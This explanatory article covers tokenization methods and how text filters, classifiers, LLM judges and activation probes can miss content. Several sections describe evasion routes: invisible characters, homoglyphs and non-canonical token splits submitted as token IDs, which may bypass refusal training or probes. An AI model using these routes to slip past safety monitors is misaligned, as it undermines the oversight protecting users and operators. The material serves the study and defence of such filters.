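# How tokenization creates blind spots in text filters and AI monitors

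## How filters and language models read text

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, processes text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are chunks of text, many of them parts of words. In a step called tokenization, a separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model takes in a sequence of these numbers and produces more, which the tokenizer turns back into text. For English, OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token.

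Companies that run language models put safety software around them. A filter decides whether a user's question or the model's answer may pass. A monitor watches a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags what looks unsafe. Some of these components compare characters and others work on tokens, and two components in one product can split the same sentence in different places. A filter can then miss something that a human reader, or the language model behind the filter, still understands.

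### From characters to embeddings

Computers store characters as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, every unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the ten-letter word "revolution" becomes 114, 101, 118, 111, 108, 117, 116, 105, 111, 110. (An accented letter such as "é" usually takes two bytes, and most Chinese characters take three.) At this stage the spelling is still intact, and a simple program could count the o's by counting the 111s, which are in fourth and ninth place.

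The tokenizer then looks for chunks that appear in its vocabulary, a fixed list of strings with a number for each. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this step with the same word, "revolution". Its made-up vocabulary holds the single letters, the fragments "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", and the whole word. With that vocabulary, the tokenizer returns one token for "revolution". A single number replaces the word's ten bytes, and that number doesn't show how many o's the word has.

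A language model uses a token's number to find its row in a table with one row for every vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted until it is useful for predicting text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes for two models that anyone can download. Both have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and an internal width of 2,880, so each embedding has 2,880 numbers and the full table holds about 579 million. The model card counts 1.16 billion parameters under "embed + unembed", about twice that figure, because each model has one table for input tokens and another for choosing output tokens.

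What a model can do with the spelling of "revolution" therefore depends on what training has stored in that row and in the layers that process it. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that a commonly discussed limitation of the mapping from bytes to token numbers is that it obscures spelling. Models still learn a good deal from training text about the letters inside their tokens, but they learn less about tokens that rarely appeared there. This is one source of glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model cannot reliably repeat or spell.

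### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text so that translation systems could handle words that weren't in their training data. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats.

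Their toy corpus has four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. They also mark the end of each word, but the run below omits the marker for brevity.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
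| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

The pair "e + s" occurs nine times, in six copies of "newest" and three of "widest". The pair "s + t" also occurs nine times, and the tie goes to the pair that comes first in the corpus. Each merge changes the counts for the next round. The pair "w + e" occurs eight times at the start, but six of those are in "newest", where the "e" is now part of "es". Its count therefore drops to two, and it is never merged.

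After four merges, the vocabulary has fourteen entries: the ten letters of the corpus and the four new tokens. The number of merges is the only setting the designer has to choose.

To split a new text, the tokenizer cuts it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest", which is not in the corpus, starts as l, o, w, e, s, t and ends as "low" and "est". If the letters are numbered 1 to 10 in order of appearance and the merged tokens 11 to 14, the model receives 14 for "low" and then 12 for "est".

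The same vocabulary also allows the split "low", "e", "s", "t", numbered 14, 4, 7, 8. Both sequences join back into "lowest". The split that the tokenizer normally produces is the canonical tokenization, and any other sequence of tokens that joins back into the same text is a non-canonical tokenization. Its depth is the number of tokens it has beyond the canonical one, here two. The number of non-canonical tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

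Real tokenizers follow the same recipe at a much larger scale, but most start from bytes instead of letters, so they can tokenize any text. They also usually attach a space to the word after it. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, "cat" with a leading space can be one token, a space followed by "cat", or smaller pieces.

### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece is the tokenization method in BERT, a 2018 Google model that became a common base for text classifiers. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) treats WordPiece as a variant of BPE that chooses merges by likelihood, meaning how probable they make the training text, rather than by raw frequency. The two methods differ more in how they split words. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) explains that WordPiece takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and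 does the same with the rest. "Johanson" may become "johan" and "##son", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Because the method works from left to right and never goes back, the first letters of a word influence where all later cuts fall. If some part of the word matches nothing, the entire word becomes a single "unknown" token. This happens mostly with rare symbols, since BERT's vocabulary includes the ordinary letters, but it erases the spelling, so two different words can reach the classifier as the same token.

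Unigram, which Kudo introduced, gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and the tokenizer picks the most probable split. Suppose "low" has probability 0.01, "est" 0.02, "lo" 0.01 and "w" 0.03. Then "low" plus "est" scores 0.0002 and "lo" plus "w" plus "est" scores 0.000006, so the tokenizer splits "lowest" into "low" and "est". To build the vocabulary, the designer starts with far too many pieces, estimates how much the likelihood of the corpus would fall without each one, keeps the most useful share (80%, for example), and repeats until the vocabulary has the desired size. Single characters always stay. The same text can often be split in several ways. In Kudo's example, "Hello World" can reach a model as 13586, 137, 255 or as 320, 7363, 255, and a translation system handles the two as completely different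 inputs.

Vocabularies have grown a great deal since 2018, when Kudo gave 16,000 to 32,000 entries as the usual size. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists sizes for ten downloadable models, ranging from 32,000 for Mistral-7B to 262,144 for Gemma 4, with Llama 3.1 at 128,256 and Qwen3.8-27B at 248,320. A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, so the model receives more words as single numbers that don't show their letters. Differences between vocabularies also mean that a classifier built on one model and a chatbot built on another will often split the same word in different places.

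### Four kinds of filter and monitor

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one as part of a product for safeguarding chatbots. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an exact match on prompts and responses, with up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each. Microsoft has a similar blocklist that also accepts regular expressions, which are patterns that can each match many spellings. A keyword rule works on characters rather than tokens, so it can check exact spelling, which is hard for language models. But it doesn't take meaning into account, and it treats a word with one letter changed as a different string.

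According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers of a traditional safety classifier collect thousands of texts, label them safe or unsafe, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The classifier never receives the written policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a classifier that splits a model's input and output into sentences and scores how likely each one is to be harmful. A modern classifier first splits text with its own tokenizer, then classifies the resulting tokens, which may differ from the ones the chatbot receives.

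A general language model can also act as a judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy in plain words and the content to check, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. But OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. It also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a judge working from the policy alone. The cybersecurity literature often calls this arrangement a text monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) defines a text monitor as a second language model that reads the first model's input and output. The second model also receives this text through a tokenizer.

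A probe takes no text at all. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer, its internal state at that point. A probe is a small classifier that takes these lists as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest form. Write x₁ to xₙ for the states of the n tokens in a prompt, all from one layer in the middle of the model, and w for a list of learned weights. The score is

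(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

and the probe raises an alarm when this average, after a shift and a rescaling to between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. Because the model has to compute the states anyway, a probe costs next to nothing. Kramár and colleagues put their best ones at less than a ten-thousandth of the price of a language-model judge with comparable accuracy, and Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini.

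The difference in accuracy between probes and judges is less settled than the difference in cost. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built for the company Reflection AI has about 350,000 parameters and produces a score at every token. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in recorded sessions of AI agents, while a judge built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. However, a language model supplied the labels for both the probe's training and the test, so part of the probe's lead may come from having learned that model's labelling patterns. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes become less reliable when the input differs from the training data, especially when it is much longer.

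Developers often chain these components. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm and sends only that content to a reasoning model. Kramár and colleagues tested a chain in which the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and passes the remaining prompts to a language model. When the chain called the language model for about 8% of prompts, it made fewer errors than either component alone, though the error bars were wide. A chain like this avoids most of the computation needed to run the language model on every prompt, but the stronger model never receives text that the first component confidently scores as harmless.

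### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a property of a text that its reader can recover but that a filter or monitor misses because of how it divides the text. The reader may be a person or the language model that the filter is meant to protect. The second case is more serious for safety, because a model must understand a harmful request to act on it.

This definition covers only failures caused by how the text is divided. Filters can also fail because someone left a word off the list, the training examples covered one language and not another, or the policy is vague. To show that the division is at fault, an experimenter has to keep the text the same, change only where it is split, and find that the filter's verdict changes. Many reports of filters failing on "altered text" do not meet that standard because their tests change the characters and the tokens together.

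### Visible changes, invisible changes and identical text

A visible change is one a person can see on the screen, such as the hyphen in "rev-olution" or a digit in place of a letter. It changes the characters, and therefore the bytes and tokens. Anyone with a keyboard can make such a change, and people often do so by accident. An exact-match rule for "revolution" no longer matches the altered word. A classifier or judge receives several small tokens instead of the usual one and has to infer the word from context.

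Some changes to a word are invisible to a reader. The text may contain a zero-width space, which takes up no room and marks where a line may break, or a Cyrillic letter shaped like a Latin one. One zero-width space adds three bytes, so the ten bytes of "revolution" become thirteen. Anyone who can paste text can make these changes, and such characters also arrive unnoticed in text copied from web pages. A program that inspects the bytes can detect them and normalize the text, or rewrite it into a standard form, before it reaches the filter.

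When the same text is split into different tokens, a filter that reads only the text cannot detect the difference. For example, a model may receive "revolution" as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" instead of the single token it would normally receive. Normalizing the text doesn't help, because every byte of the word is unchanged. Joining the tokens into text and tokenizing that text again restores the canonical tokenization. Unusual splits matter because models can still understand them. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions do so surprisingly well.

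A user cannot submit a non-canonical tokenization through an ordinary chat window. The window accepts text, which the provider's tokenizer encodes with a fixed procedure that always produces the canonical tokenization. To submit a non-canonical one, a user must be able to supply token numbers directly.

People who run a model on their own machines can easily give it token numbers instead of text. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, accepts either as a prompt, as vLLM's *LLM Inputs* documents, and vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes how to supply embeddings instead. Some hosted services also accept tokens. The interface in OpenAI's *Create completion* takes arrays of tokens as well as text, although the three models it lists by name (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002) are old.

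Noncanonical tokenizations can also arise by accident. In the toy vocabulary above, the canonical tokenization of "lowest" is "low", "est". A program that tokenizes "lo" and "west" separately and then joins the results gets "lo", "w", "est" instead. Software that assembles prompts from parts can make this mistake, and no user would notice.

The danger depends on who controls the filters. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately can usually switch off any filters around it, so they have no need to trick them. The only safeguard left is the model's own training to refuse. On a hosted service that accepts token numbers, the user can't switch off the filters, and the danger depends on what the provider feeds them. If a keyword rule, classifier or judge receives the rejoined text, it gets exactly the string it would have got from a chat window, so the unusual split cannot affect its verdict.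 The split could still affect a judge that receives the user's token numbers directly, or a probe, which works on states that the model computed from those tokens.

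## What the mathematics of tokenization implies

A tokenizer consists of an encoding function, τ (tau), which turns a string into tokens, and a decoding function, κ (kappa), which turns tokens back into a string. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) calls a tokenizer exact if decoding undoes encoding, so that κ(τ(x)) = x for every string x. An exact tokenizer never gives two different strings the same tokens, because decoding could not return both. The single token for "revolution" therefore still determines all ten letters, and a model that miscounts them has not learned enough about what the token stands for.

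Some tokenizers destroy information. Many implementations lowercase the text, strip accents or remove punctuation before they split it, and each of these steps can give two different strings the same tokens. BERT's "unknown" token has the same effect. A classifier cannot learn to distinguish two strings if its tokenizer gives them the same tokens.

Even with an exact tokenizer, decoding a token sequence t and encoding the result may not return t. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this round trip as a test, counting a sequence as canonical exactly when τ(κ(t)) = t. In its examples from the tokenizer of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, "th" and "e" become the single token "the"; "Th" and "ing" become "T" and "hing"; and "Th" and "inging" become three tokens, "T", "hing" and "ing". So a non-canonical tokenization can have a depth of zero or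 minus one. A program that looks only for prompts with unusually many tokens would miss these cases, but the round-trip test catches them.

### Counting the tokenizations of a string

Steger and colleagues use a made-up vocabulary that contains the whole word "revolution", the pieces "re", "ol" and "ution", and the single letters. The canonical tokenization is the whole word as one token. Every other tokenization consists of "re" or its two letters, then "v", then "ol" or its two letters, then "ution" or its five letters. That makes 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the word has nine tokenizations in total.

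| Tokenization of "revolution" | Number of tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| revolution | 1 | 0 |
| re, v, ol, ution | 4 | 3 |
| r, e, v, ol, ution | 5 | 4 |
| re, v, o, l, ution | 5 | 4 |
| r, e, v, o, l, ution | 6 | 5 |
| re, v, ol, u, t, i, o, n | 8 | 7 |
| r, e, v, ol, u, t, i, o, n | 9 | 8 |
| re, v, o, l, u, t, i, o, n | 9 | 8 |
| r, e, v, o, l, u, t, i, o, n | 10 | 9 |

A program can count the possible tokenizations of a text without listing them, and the work grows only in proportion to the text's length. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta et al., 2025) describes a method that starts at the end of the string and works backwards. At each position, the program looks up which tokens could come next and adds up the counts for the positions where those tokens end. In "revolution", there are two ways to tokenize the rest of the word from the "u",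 four from the "o" before the "l", and nine from the "r". Of those nine, four start with the token "r", four start with "re", and one is the whole word as a single token.

The number of tokenizations grows much faster. If the vocabulary contained every possible chunk, each of the nine gaps between the letters of "revolution" could be cut or left uncut, which gives 2⁹ = 512 tokenizations, and each additional letter would double the number. Real vocabularies lack most chunks, but the growth is still exponential. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 model. The number is finite as long as every token stands for at least one character, because a string of n characters then contains at most n tokens.

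### The probability of a string

A language model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence t gives the probability of the sequence, P(t). Several sequences spell the same string, so the probability that the model produces the string x is a sum:

P(x) = Σ P(t), over all t in T(x)

Here T(x) is the set of all tokenizations of x. For "revolution", the sum has nine terms, and none is zero because the last step of a language model, the softmax function, converts scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. As Vieira and colleagues point out, the model therefore gives some probability to sequences that could never occur in its training data.

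The sum is easy to compute when the probability of a token does not depend on its neighbors, as in the Unigram method. With the earlier values of 0.01 for "low", 0.01 for "lo", 0.03 for "w" and 0.02 for "est", the probabilities of the two ways to write "low" add up to 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0103. Multiplying by 0.02 gives 0.000206 for both splits of "lowest" together, and the program has to handle "est" only once. *What Language is This?* (2026), which uses such probabilities to identify the language of a text, reports that summing over all splits took only about 1.7 times as long as finding the best one.

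This shortcut doesn't work for a language model. The probability of "est" after "low" may differ from its probability after "lo" and "w", so the program has to score the same ending again for every tokenization of the beginning. This is infeasible when there are 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations.

Geh and colleagues proved that no efficient method can find a string's most likely tokenization, or sum the probabilities of all its tokenizations, for every possible language model, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a second list holds, where each clause mentions at most three variables. The proof turns the puzzle into a string with one "abc" for each variable and one "d" for each clause. The vocabulary allows only two splits of "abc":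 "a" and "bc", which stand for true, or "ab" and "c", which stand for false. A specially built language model then gives each "d" a high probability if the earlier splits satisfy its clause and a low one if they don't. A tokenization is likely only if it solves the puzzle, so the most likely tokenization shows whether a solution exists, and the sum over all tokenizations reveals how many solutions there are. Finding the most likely tokenization is NP-complete, and computing the sum is #P-hard.

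This worst-case result assumes that a language model can represent any pattern of probabilities, including the artificial one in the proof. It does not show how hard the sum is to compute for a particular trained model and an ordinary sentence.

In practice, the canonical term usually accounts for nearly all of the sum. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the full sum by sampling and compared it with the canonical term. The logarithms of the two differed by no more than 0.5% in most cases, but by more for text with long, complex words. Pohl and colleagues found much of the remaining probability in near neighbors of the canonical sequence, such as those with one token split in two. They also found that the usual sampling method often underestimates the sum, so the true gap may be somewhat larger than such measurements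 suggest.

Sometimes, however, a non-canonical split is more probable than the canonical one. Google's Gemma canonically splits "tongueless" into "tong", "uel" and "ess", but gives that split 47% of the string's probability and the more natural "tongue" and "less" 52%. Geh and colleagues found a larger gap for the invented word "Hypnopaturist", where the canonical split gets 0.04% and a single non-canonical one gets 99.5%.

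Models also produce non-canonical sequences on their own, more often in longer outputs. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) offers an explanation. It proves that under BPE, Unigram and WordPiece, adding tokens to the end of a non-canonical sequence never makes it canonical, so one unusual choice makes the whole output non-canonical. In the samples of Geh and colleagues, most non-canonical outputs were not English, and many contained code or characters from other scripts. A monitor that reads a model's output tokens directly can therefore encounter unusual splits even without an attacker.

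Vieira and colleagues show that a developer can prevent this by allowing only canonical outputs. If Z is the share of a model's probability that falls on canonical sequences, the restriction improves the model's fit to canonical text by exactly −log Z, or about 0.15 bits per text when Z is 0.9. But the restriction applies only to what the model writes. A prompt can still be a sequence that the model would almost never produce, and the model has to respond to it.

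### Retokenizing the text to be predicted

How a model responds to unusual splits depends on its training. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, prove two propositions about this, one for the text that a model predicts and one for the prompt before it. Both concern the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss on a text is −log of the probability that the model gives it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a text with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats.

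Suppose a program splits each training text x at random, choosing the tokenization t with probability q(t|x). Write X for a random training text, T for its random tokenization and E for the average over both. The first proposition is

E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(·|X))] + E[KL(q(·|X) ‖ P(·|X))]

The left side is the loss on tokens. The first term on the right is the loss on the text itself, regardless of how the model splits it. H, the entropy of the random splitting, measures how unpredictable the splitting is. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probability distribution over the possible splits of the text is from q. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

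The proof starts from the fact that the probability of a tokenization t is the probability of its text x times the probability of that split given the text: P(t) = P(x) · P(t|x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging −log P(t|x) over random splits gives the entropy plus the divergence.

The model can reduce the divergence to zero by learning to imitate the random splitting, but it cannot reduce the entropy. If the program picks one of the nine tokenizations of "revolution" with equal probability, the entropy is log 9, or about 2.2 nats. This is added to the model's loss at every occurrence of the word, even if the model predicts the text perfectly. For the abstract with 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations, uniform splitting would add more than 614 nats. An ordinary tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, so the entropy is zero.

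### Retokenizing only the prompt

The second proposition covers training in which the program splits the prompt at random but leaves the continuation canonical, and counts the loss only on the continuation. Write Z for the prompt, t_Z for its random tokenization, X for the continuation and t_c(X) for the canonical tokenization of X. Let μ be the true distribution of continuations. Then

E[−log P(t_c(X) | t_Z)] = H(X|Z) + E[KL(μ(·|Z) ‖ P(·|t_Z))] + E[−log P(t_c(X) | X, t_Z)]

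H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the continuation that remains once the prompt is known. The next term measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution, and the last is the loss added by any probability the model gives to non-canonical tokenizations of the continuation. These two terms can shrink towards zero, so the lowest possible loss is H(X|Z), the same as in ordinary training.

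The entropy of the splitting has disappeared because the program's choice of split depends only on the prompt. Given the prompt, which of the nine tokenizations of "revolution" it chose provides no further information about the continuation. Suppose that people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. The lowest possible loss is 0.61 nats, and a model can reach it by predicting 70% and 30% on every tokenization of the question. If it predicts 50% and 50% on one unusual split, its loss there rises to 0.69 nats. Training on that split would push the predictions back towards 70% and 30%.

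The result also holds if training always uses the worst tokenization of each prompt instead of a random one. It assumes that the model is flexible enough to match the true distribution on every tokenization at once. A real model has a limited number of parameters, so it may lose some accuracy. Wolf and colleagues saw some loss of benchmark accuracy when they trained models to behave consistently across retokenized prompts.

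### Why ordinary training leaves the other tokenizations open

Ordinary training always uses the canonical tokenization instead of the random splitting described above. The loss therefore measures the model's predictions only after the canonical version of each prompt. If the prompt is the single word "revolution", the loss covers one of its nine tokenizations.

Suppose one model refuses a harmful request however it is tokenized, while another refuses only the canonical tokenization and complies with all the others. If both models assign the same probabilities to every canonical sequence, they have the same loss on any canonical training set, however large, even if it consists entirely of refusals.

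Trained models are unlikely to be as extreme as the second one, because they use the same parameters for every input. Tokenizers split rare words into pieces, so ordinary text contains many word fragments. Wolf and colleagues suggest that models learn to read unusual splits from seeing these fragments. But the loss has no term that rewards treating all splits of a request alike, so a model can learn to understand a request that is split unusually without also learning to refuse it.

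A probe can have the same gap because it works on the states that the user's own split produces. If its developer trained it only on canonical prompts, that training doesn't determine how it should score the states from any other split.

The propositions guarantee that the best response stays the same only when two token sequences decode to exactly the same string. The hyphenated "rev-olution" is a different string from "revolution" and has its own canonical tokenization, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It may well occur in training data, and people may respond to it differently than to the plain word.

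### A bound on how far the output can move

Steger and colleagues try to cap the damage that an unusual split can do. They consider an attacker who may choose any tokenization within a distance k of the original, and ask how much the model's output can change in the worst case, on average over inputs. Their theorem puts the change at no more than

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d−1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k

W is the embedding table, ‖W‖ measures how much W can stretch a vector, and d is the width of the embeddings. C₁ depends on the weights of the attention step, in which the model combines information from different tokens, and C₂ depends on the weights after that step. The theorem assumes a model with a single layer, embeddings of limited size, and activation functions that never enlarge the difference between two inputs.

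The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1 in the row for the token's number. Replacing a token moves the 1 to another row, which changes the column by √2. Replacing k tokens changes the table of columns by at most √(2k), and the other factors in the bound limit how much the model can magnify that change. Because of the square root, the bound for k = 8 is only twice the bound for k = 2.

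The number k includes only the new tokens, not the ones they replace, so it is not the same as the depth. Splitting one token in two gives k = 2 at a depth of 1, and splitting "revolution" into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" gives k = 4 at a depth of 3.

The proof has a gap because splitting a token, unlike replacing one, shifts every token after it. If a ten-token prompt starts with "revolution" and an attacker splits that word into four tokens, the other nine move three places to the right, so nearly every column may change, not just four. C₁ also includes a factor of n, the number of tokens, in the proof but not in the theorem statement. Splitting raises n, so the bound should grow faster than the square root of k.

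Even a repaired bound of this kind would have little to do with tokenization in particular. The proof uses only the number of tokens that change, not the fact that the text stays the same, so it would give the same value of γ if the attacker replaced "revolution" with an unrelated word. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a small value would guarantee stable behavior, but a large one would not show that a model is fragile. Current language models have dozens of layers, and multiplying the constants for each layer would usually make the bound very loose.

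Measuring the gap in a trained model therefore takes experiments. When Wolf and colleagues split single tokens in test sentences, most splits barely affected the model's predictions, but a few affected them a great deal. Whether an outsider can deliver such a split to the model depends on whether the service accepts token numbers.

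## Tests of spelling, counting and exact matching

Chatbots used to give a wrong number when people asked how many r's are in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the model received the word as tokens rather than as a sequence of letters.

That explanation is incomplete, because an exact tokenizer preserves the spelling. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, give the example of "undeclared", which Google's Gemma 4 splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared". These tokens contain one, zero and one "e", so the word has two. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether trained models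 have learned those counts and whether they use them when they answer.

### What models learn about the letters in a token

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) measured how much information a token's embedding holds about its letters. They trained a probe to predict from the embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so Sato and Sasano gave the "yes" and "no" groups the same mix of token lengths. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while the probe was right 67.1% of the time for BERT, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 84.0% for GPT-J, a larger open model from 2021. For a small model that they trained themselves, accuracy was 80.4% on tokens of up to three characters and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more.

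They retrained the small model on altered text to find out where the information comes from. In one version they replaced every letter at random, which destroyed all words and spelling rules. The probe still reached 58.2% with BPE tokens, but only 50% when each whole word was a token. The difference comes from the merge rules. In the toy vocabulary that contains "low" and "est", the token "lo" never comes directly before "w" inside a word, because the tokenizer would merge the two into "low". A model can use many such gaps to learn something about the letters at the edges of its tokens.

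In another version, Sato and Sasano replaced each token with its own fixed random string. This kept the grammar but broke the link between spelling and meaning, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8%. Related words such as "dreams" and "dreaming" share letters as well as meaning, so a model that learns what words mean also learns a little about how to spell them. Models pick up knowledge of letters as a by-product of learning to predict text, which helps explain why that knowledge is so uneven.

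A model can do more with a token than its embedding alone would suggest. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models with roughly seven billion parameters to spell single tokens. They used only tokens that begin a word and consist of at least five lowercase letters. Each prompt showed three worked examples, such as "hello" followed by "h e l l o", and an answer counted only if every letter was right. Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, and Amber-6.7B, an open model with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy then fell from letter to letter but stayed above 70% through the fifth. (Glitch tokens are an extreme case.)

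To spell a longer word, a model has to get every token right. Suppose that a word consists of three tokens like the ones in this test, and that an error in one token doesn't affect the others. The chance of a perfect spelling is then

0.5886 × 0.5886 × 0.5886 ≈ 0.20 for Amber-6.7B

0.9441 × 0.9441 × 0.9441 ≈ 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B

At a success rate of 94% per token, about one in six three-token words would still contain a mistake. Real three-token words would probably do better, because many of their tokens are short, like the "cl" in "undeclared", and short tokens are easier. Errors may also cluster in the same words, which would leave more words with no errors. Hiraoka and Inui did not test words of several tokens, so the calculation only illustrates how errors can add up.

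Hiraoka and Inui also used probes to find where in the model the spelling comes from. In three of the four models, a probe could predict a token's first letter from its embedding with more than 80% accuracy, but it did worse on each later letter. Probes on the later layers predicted all the letters almost perfectly. In LLaMA3-8B the improvement came suddenly, a little less than halfway through the layers. In three models it came at the layer where the model draws most heavily on the token it is spelling. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the model has learned to spell step by step. A model may therefore write out a token's letters correctly and still fail when it has to use them without writing them out.

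### Counting letters and finding their positions

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, tested that second ability using 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a public collection of text. They wrote questions that a one-line program can answer. Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell out the word first.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
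|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first occurrence, counting from 0 | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last occurrence, counting from 0 | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The average over all tasks was 50.3%. Counting how often a letter appears in a word, as in the well-known "strawberry" question, was the easiest of the four question types, and questions about position were the hardest.

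Uzan and Pinter then checked which properties of a word correlate with wrong answers. For counting one letter, the correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens was only −0.05 on average. The correlation with the true count was −0.31, so models did worse when the letter occurred more often. The number of tokens therefore accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in correctness, and the true count for about 10% (the squares of the correlations).

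Tokens mattered more for questions about position. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, with a correlation of about −0.25 in both tasks, and no other property had a stronger link with its errors. The pattern was less clear in the weaker models, whose errors in finding a letter's first occurrence depended more, on average, on how far into the word the letter was.

The word "undeclared" shows why finding a letter's position is harder than counting letters. To count the r's, a model needs to know only how many each token contains. To find the position of the "r", it has to know that the letter is second in "ared" and that the two earlier tokens have six letters in total, which puts the "r" at position 8.

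Models may make more errors at higher true counts because they favor the answer "1", rather than because they have difficulty counting. A letter that occurs in an ordinary word usually occurs only once, so a model that always answered "1" would be right about most words and wrong about every word with a higher count. This would produce the same negative correlation. Uzan and Pinter did find that models tend to give counts that are too low.

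### Counts that get lost inside the model

A test can expose this habit if "1" is the correct answer no more often than other numbers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. A typical prompt was an unfinished sentence about the number of i's in "distribution", and the most probable next token counted as the model's answer. The study tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with two to nine billion parameters. Most scored close to 33%, the rate for guessing. Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers about evenly over the three numbers. Versions trained to follow instructions did little better, at around 40%.

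Mistral-7B, a model of about the same size, scored 71.7% on Uzan and Pinter's letter-counting task. The prompts and models differ, but how often the answer is "1" could explain much of the gap. A high score on ordinary words is therefore weak evidence that a model counts letters.

The failing models still contained information about the right answer. Datta and colleagues trained probes on the internal state at the last token of the word, and in most layers these probes recovered the count more than 80% of the time for words outside their training data. The probes also worked when the model went on to give a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model the researchers examined most closely, probe accuracy was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information had not reached that position.

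Datta and colleagues converted each model's internal state after every layer into a provisional answer and tracked its probability from layer to layer. In prompts that ended in a wrong answer, the final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7% in Llama-3.2-3B.

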